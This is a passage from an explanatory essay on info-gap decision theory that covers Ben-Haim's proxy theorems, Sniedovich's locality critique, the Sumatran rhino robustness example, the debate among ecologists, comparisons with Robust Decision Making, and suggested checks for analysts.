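This is Ben-Haim's best answer to the charge, but it depends on what counts as "large". A robustness of 10 is ample if the estimate could be off by 5, but inadequate if it could be off by 50. He leaves this to the analyst's judgement, and elsewhere he treats "how robust is robust enough?" as a value judgement. Values are part of it, since people differ in how much safety they want, but the answer also depends on a question of fact. The analyst needs to know how wrong the estimate might be, and does not know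 this under severe uncertainty.

The answer also weakens one of his arguments against fixed-horizon worst-case analysis, which was that people may have no idea how wrong their estimate could be. They need some idea of this to judge whether a robustness is large. Still, info-gap makes the task easier, because the analyst only has to judge whether an error greater than the calculated robustness is a serious possibility, rather than name a horizon in advance.

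### When more robustness means a better chance of success

Ben-Haim also argues that robustness can serve as a proxy for probability. His paper *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011) proves three "proxy theorems", which give conditions under which the more robust of two decisions is also more likely to succeed. Under these conditions, the decision maker can tell which decision is more likely to succeed without knowing the probabilities, but not how likely it is to succeed.

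All three theorems require the loss to depend on a single unknown number and to move in one direction as that number rises. Each decision then has a threshold that separates success from failure.

One of Ben-Haim's examples is an animal with an hour left to feed. Its present site supplies energy at a known rate of 1 unit an hour. It estimates that another site would supply 1.1 units an hour, but that figure is very uncertain. If the animal needs 0.9 units to survive the night and stays for 0.4 of an hour before moving, it will survive as long as the other site supplies at least 0.83 units an hour. If it moves after 0.1 of an hour, the other site must supply at least 0.89. Staying longer is therefore more robust. It also succeeds whenever leaving early does, so it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities. If the animal needs more than 1 unit, leaving early is better.

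This is the same pattern as C and D. Ben-Haim's Proposition 2 covers such cases, where neither the neighbourhoods nor the probabilities depend on the decision.

The farmer's problem is harder because each variety has its own yield, estimate and likely error. For problems of this kind, Ben-Haim's Proposition 1 requires the info-gap model and the true probabilities to be "coherent". Roughly, the decision more likely to keep the unknown on the safe side of its threshold must also be the one whose threshold lies farther beyond the edge of its neighbourhood. He proved that, under some technical conditions, such as neighbourhoods that expand without jumps, robustness is a proxy for probability if and only if coherence holds.

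By Proposition 3, the analyst can obtain coherence by finding a scale on which the unknown has the same probability distribution whatever the decision, and building the neighbourhoods on that scale. For example, the farmer could measure the familiar variety's error in units of 1 tonne and the new variety's in units of 3 tonnes. With a requirement of 30 tonnes, the familiar variety fails if its yield is more than 2 units below the estimate, and the new variety if its yield is more than 1.33 units below. If the errors in these units have the same distribution for both varieties, the familiar one is at least as likely to succeed.

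A farmer facing severe uncertainty has no obvious way to know that the errors match. Ben-Haim suggested that competition or trial and error could select for coherent models, since animals and firms that have them would tend to survive even if they don't know what coherence is. That is plausible for choices that recur often, like foraging, but it is little help to someone making a decision once.

The theorems do not cover decisions A and B. Under a uniform distribution, A has a 20% chance of success and B a 99% chance, although A is twice as robust. Neither the neighbourhoods nor the probabilities depend on the decision, but the outcome does not change in only one direction as u rises, since B succeeds, then fails, then succeeds again.

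Ben-Haim notes that an analyst can often meet the one-direction condition by treating the outcome as the unknown. For A and B this replaces one difficulty with another, because the probabilities of the outcome depend on the decision and the analyst must then establish coherence. He acknowledges in an appendix that the two rankings can disagree when each decision succeeds in some cases where the other fails, and he cites work by Davidovitch showing that a proxy theorem needs very strict conditions.

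### Measuring how much of the range a decision covers

Sniedovich's comparison with an unbounded space makes every finite neighbourhood negligible. His objection therefore applies equally to a robustness of 2 and a robustness of 2 million, so it can't be used to distinguish a good decision from a bad one. For example, a beam that can carry a thousand times its expected load withstands only a negligible fraction of all conceivable loads, but no engineer would call it fragile for that reason.

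The fraction also depends on the scale. If u can be any number from zero upwards, the interval from 0 to 9 is a negligible part of the range. But if the analyst records the same quantity as u/(1 + u), the range runs from 0 to 1 and the same interval covers 90% of it.

Comparing 99% with 20% for A and B relies on a similar assumption over a bounded range, that every unit of length has the same weight, much as Laplace's rule gives every state the same probability. Someone who accepts that weighting should choose B. But Ben-Haim denies that an info-gap model implies a uniform distribution, and says it is compatible with infinitely many. For example, if u is certain to fall between 55 and 56, A always succeeds and B always fails.

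A worst-case analysis over the whole range doesn't help, because A and B both fail somewhere. An analyst could test a representative sample of values instead, but must decide what makes it representative. Sniedovich's 2007 paper quotes advice from the robust-optimisation specialists Rustem and Howe to choose scenarios "among genuinely likely values". That requires judging likelihood, which Sniedovich's own definition of severe uncertainty excludes.

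The example shows that an info-gap analyst who picks A needs a reason to care more about values near 50 than about values far from it, but it does not prove that B is the right choice. The model gives no such reason because it assigns no likelihoods. Any such reason comes from knowledge about the quality of the estimate.

### The choice of distance

The philosopher of science Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, agreed with Sniedovich that info-gap theory tests local robustness and is clearly inadequate if the estimate is grossly mistaken. He nevertheless valued it for letting scientists start from their best model, and thought it could improve on naive maximisation of expected utility.

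In a 2011 draft, which Sniedovich quoted in a review, Sprenger also objected that the analyst has to choose how to measure distance from the estimate. He said this choice is likely to affect the outcome, and that writers on info-gap often don't discuss it. He also doubted whether the approach makes sense for non-linear systems such as the climate, where the set of acceptable values can have an awkward shape. The gap in B's successes is a simple example of such a shape. In the published article, he says only that other reasonable measures of distance exist.

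In the farmer's example, changing the measure can change which variety wins, even with the same estimates and requirement. With a requirement of 30 tonnes, the familiar variety wins by 2 to 1.33 because the farmer judged that the new variety's estimate could miss by three times as much. If the farmer had judged that it could miss by twice as much, the two would tie at 2. At one and a half times as much, the new variety would win by 2.67 to 2.

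## What the critique changed in applied work

Conservation managers often have to act on poor data, and many of those who took up info-gap theory were conservation researchers. Several of them later criticized it.

### The Sumatran rhino

By the mid-1980s the Sumatran rhinoceros survived only in a few small populations. In 1987 Maguire and colleagues used a decision tree to compare ways of saving it, and captive breeding had the highest expected value. When managers tried it, numbers did not rise, and capturing wild animals seriously harmed at least some populations. In *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (2005), Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues reworked a simplified version of the problem to see how errors in the estimates would affect the ranking.

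They compared captive breeding with a new reserve and with translocation (moving animals to another site). They assumed that one of four threats was causing the decline, and gave each threat a probability. For each option, they estimated the chance that the population would survive for 30 years. They chose the figures subjectively, for illustration.

| Cause of decline | Probability | Survival: translocation | Survival: new reserve | Survival: captive breeding |
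|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected chance of survival | | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.195 |

The reward is the expected chance of survival in the last row. The horizon α is a fractional error, so at α = 0.5 every probability and every survival figure can be up to 50% too high or too low, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1.

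Regan and colleagues reported that captive breeding had the best worst case until α reached about 0.15, when the new reserve overtook it. Beyond 0.4, captive breeding had the worst. Managers who required an expected chance of at least 0.12 would choose captive breeding, though with little room for error. If they accepted 0.07, the new reserve was the most robust option, with a robustness of about 0.34. No option could meet a requirement of 0.2, even with perfect estimates.

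The ranking changes because, in the worst case, a larger α lowers all the survival figures and shifts probability towards demographic accidents, the chance runs of births and deaths that can wipe out a small population. Captive breeding does almost nothing to prevent those. The published estimates and neighbourhoods give a lowest expected chance of survival at horizon α of (1 − α)(0.195 − 0.185α) for captive breeding and (1 − α)(0.14 − 0.05α) for the new reserve.

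These formulas do not reproduce the published crossing points; they give about 0.41 for the first and about 0.71 for the second. With them, captive breeding and the new reserve are practically tied at a requirement of 0.07, each with a robustness of about 0.41. A stricter requirement still favours captive breeding, and a more lenient one the reserve.

Captive breeding may have failed for reasons other than wrong estimates, so its failure does not prove that the info-gap ranking was right. Regan and colleagues listed wrong estimates as only one of several possible explanations. The decision tree might have left out a threat, which varying the numbers in the table could not reveal. Several threats might also have acted together, or the rhinos might have been unlucky.

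Regan and colleagues also wrote that ordinary sensitivity analysis, unlike info-gap, only measures how stable the results are around the chosen inputs. Critics soon made the same complaint about info-gap.

### The debate among ecologists

Mark Burgman, who co-wrote the rhino study, defended the theory in a research newsletter in 2008. Sniedovich (2008) quoted him at length in a rebuttal, *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*. Burgman argued that a manager eventually has to buy the reserve or build the fence, and at that point wants to know how far the chosen model can be wrong before the outcome becomes unacceptable.

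Sniedovich replied that choosing a plan does not improve the estimate behind it. He also pointed out that ecologists had been using info-gap to select decisions, not just to check decisions they had already made, and cited the rhino paper as an example. He was right about that paper, which ranks the options by robustness. Burgman's question is still worth asking about a plan, but a manager can ask it without believing that info-gap copes with severe uncertainty.

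In 2012 Sniedovich published the locality argument in *Ecological Applications*, the journal that had published the rhino study. He wrote that radius-of-stability models were "utterly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty.

The next year, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) published a broader assessment, *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*. They reviewed the method's use in ecology, where they counted more than 20 studies, and advised ecologists not to adopt it as a default for severe uncertainty, however one defines the term. Like Sniedovich, they objected that the analysis is local and that its results are sensitive to the initial estimate. They also objected that analysts choose arbitrarily how the neighbourhoods grow, and that analysts assume some values are more believable than others without grounds in the theory.

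Hall and Harvey's 2009 work on flood risk contains an example of the last problem. Sniedovich noted in a review that they assumed values become "increasingly unlikely" the further they lie from the estimate. This assumption would be a good reason to start from the estimate, but an analyst has to defend it separately.

Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists had applied info-gap almost entirely to errors in parameters. They had usually ignored errors in model structure and dependence between parameters, which can be just as severe. The rhino study, for example, treats the four threats as alternatives, although its authors thought all four were probably at work together.

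Hayes and colleagues called the impact of Sniedovich's analysis "profound", in a passage Sniedovich later added to his 2008 rebuttal. But their advice was milder than his. They asked future users of info-gap to explain why it should give useful answers in their situation, which leaves room for cases where it does.

Burgman and Regan answered Sniedovich in a 2014 letter, *Information-gap decision theory fills a gap in ecological applications*. *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* (McCarthy 2014), a review by a colleague at Melbourne, includes part of their case. They argued that analysts often cannot guess probability distributions reliably, and that it may then be more practical to put a horizon of uncertainty around a model and ask how stable the ranking of decisions is. Robustness curves show part of this, but not whether the ranking would hold under a different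 starting estimate. Sniedovich replied in the same journal that older models had already filled any such gap.

McCarthy had published four papers using info-gap, but he now agreed with its critics that it can handle less uncertainty than claimed. His example was a manager deciding how long to search a site for an invasive plant. Missing the plant leads to extra costs later, and the best estimate of those costs is, say, 7. In one info-gap model the upper limit on the cost is 7(1 + α), and in another it is 7 + α. At α = 1, the first allows a cost of 14 and the second only 8. McCarthy found that the most robust search time changed with the choice of model and with the initial estimates. A manager with no reasonable best guess would have no basis for picking one answer over another.

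Sniedovich replied to Burgman and Regan that info-gap still requires the kind of guesswork involved in specifying probabilities. Someone who specifies a probability distribution needs a central value and a description of the spread around it, and an info-gap analyst needs much the same to specify neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods carry less information than a full distribution, so the two are not equivalent, but analysts who cannot justify a distribution may have just as much trouble justifying the neighbourhoods.

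McCarthy also showed that a probabilistic approach can sometimes work without the awkward estimates. Suppose the manager wants to minimise the chance of spending more than 6 hours in total, and removing the plant takes 3 hours if the search finds it. The best plan is to search for 3 hours, which leaves just enough time for removal. This plan is best whatever the probability that the plant is there and whatever the detection rate, as long as missing the plant would add more than 6 hours. The manager is satisficing, as Ben-Haim recommends, but without an info-gap model.

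David Fox, of Environmetrics Australia, joined the debate in May 2014. He, Hayes and McCarthy had worked with Ben-Haim on a 2007 paper that used info-gap to choose sample sizes. Fox now described that paper as a solution in search of a problem, and thought that existing methods might have handled the task better. He saw nothing fundamentally wrong with info-gap, but thought that without its difficult mathematics it was little more than a formal version of deterministic sensitivity analysis, and doubted that anyone needed it.

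Fox thought Sniedovich had sometimes attacked people instead of arguments, but credited him with making users think harder about their models. Fox wanted case studies in which decisions based on info-gap had turned out better than those based on traditional methods. The rhino study could not supply that evidence, because nobody had acted on its ranking.

### Comparisons with methods that search more widely

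Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed Robust Decision Making, in which analysts run each candidate policy through many possible futures and then look for the conditions under which it fails. Unlike info-gap, it does not work outwards from a best estimate. Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) compared the two methods in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*. Both methods had an experienced advocate on the team, since Jim Hall had written on info-gap with Ben-Haim.

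They applied both methods to alternative paths for greenhouse gas emissions. According to Sniedovich's review of a 2011 draft, they used a version of DICE-07, a model that links the economy and the climate. Their version allowed a major Atlantic current to collapse if carbon dioxide passed an unknown threshold. They considered four strategies and 2,662 combinations of values for four uncertain quantities.

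Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. They noted that the methods differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains and losses and imprecise information about probability. The similar recommendations suggest that a local test does not necessarily mislead policymakers. But they come from one problem with four strategies, so they are weak evidence of how often the methods would disagree on other problems.

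Sniedovich's main objection was that a local analysis was unnecessary. Four strategies and 2,662 combinations give 10,648 results, which a computer can easily check one by one. The objection is strong, because an analyst who has all the results has no reason to stop at the first failure. The analyst could still report the distance to the nearest failure, along with the number and location of the others.

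Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) chose the two methods in *Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management* mainly to contrast local and global tests of a water system. However, the info-gap analysis assessed strategies that the analysts had drawn up beforehand, whereas the robust optimisation generated its own. Any difference between the resulting plans could therefore come from the search for strategies as well as from the test of robustness.

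Other researchers left info-gap out of their comparisons. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, tested ways of measuring robustness on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 1-2022*, quoted their two reasons for excluding info-gap, which were that it assesses robustness only locally and that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. The second reason applies only to simple versions of the model, since an analyst can let some neighbourhoods grow faster than others, as the farmer does for the new variety of wheat.

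### Info-gap after the debate

Info-gap remained part of the field after the critique. The 2019 handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, edited by Marchau and colleagues, presented it as one of five main approaches. The others were Robust Decision Making, two methods for plans that adapt over time, and Engineering Options Analysis. One chapter explained info-gap and another applied it to the design of a mechanical latch.

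The handbook's introduction describes info-gap as using "a local robustness model". Sniedovich drew attention to this phrase because it matches his own description of the method, yet the handbook recommends info-gap for deep uncertainty. He complained that neither of the info-gap chapters discussed the problem. In a separate review of Ben-Haim's chapter, he wrote that it continued to ignore well-documented criticisms.

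Engineers have also used info-gap widely in energy planning. Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi (2019) reviewed studies of electricity retailers, large consumers and power systems in *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems*. A retailer, for example, buys power at changing market prices and sells it at a fixed price. It sets the highest total cost it can accept, then looks for the purchasing plan that can withstand the largest error in the price forecast.

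Majidi and colleagues praised info-gap for needing less data than other methods and listed robust optimisation as a separate technique. That classification is closer to Ben-Haim's view of the theory than to Sniedovich's. The locality charge is less damaging here than in conservation, because an electricity company can compare its forecasts with actual prices every day. It can learn how large its errors usually are and judge whether a plan's robustness covers them. With such a record, it could often estimate probabilities as well, and the uncertainty would then no longer be severe.

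### Checks for users

Anyone who uses info-gap can test for the weaknesses its critics identified, most simply by repeating the analysis from a very different estimate. In the rhino study, if poaching had a probability of 0.5 and demographic accidents 0.1, instead of the other way round, the expected chance of survival would be 0.551 with captive breeding and 0.204 with a new reserve. Captive breeding would also be the most robust option at every requirement it could meet, so the case for the reserve depends on demographic accidents being the main threat.

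A second check looks for failures across the whole range. If the survival figures are right but the four probabilities could be anything, the new reserve always meets a requirement of 0.07, because its lowest survival figure is 0.09. Captive breeding can fail only if the probability of demographic accidents is above about 0.68. The two options had almost the same robustness, but this search separates them and shows managers which threat to investigate. A fuller search would also vary the survival figures and show how much the reserve's result depends on that 0.09.

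Larger problems require sampling, which can miss failures. Decision B in the earlier example fails only between 55 and 56 on a scale from 0 to 100. A uniform random sample of 50 values would miss that band about 60% of the time. An info-gap analysis starting from 50 would find it immediately, so it is worth running both. Analysts can list the failures they find without judging how likely they are, but they need weights before they can use the number of failures as a score.

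Users should also justify the shape and scale of the neighbourhoods. Regan and colleagues allowed the same percentage error in the probabilities and the survival figures. If the probabilities could err by only half as much, the near tie at a requirement of 0.07 would disappear, and captive breeding would be more robust, at 0.52 against 0.46. An analyst who has no reason to prefer one scale should report the results for several.

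Finally, the analyst should say what would make a robustness large enough, ideally before calculating it. A robustness of 0.41 in the rhino study means that every figure in the table can be off by up to 41%. Larger errors are easy to imagine in subjective estimates. Managers could ask several experts for independent figures and see whether they differ by more than 41%. Even close agreement would not show that the errors are smaller than that, because, as McCarthy warned, experts frequently underestimate their uncertainty.
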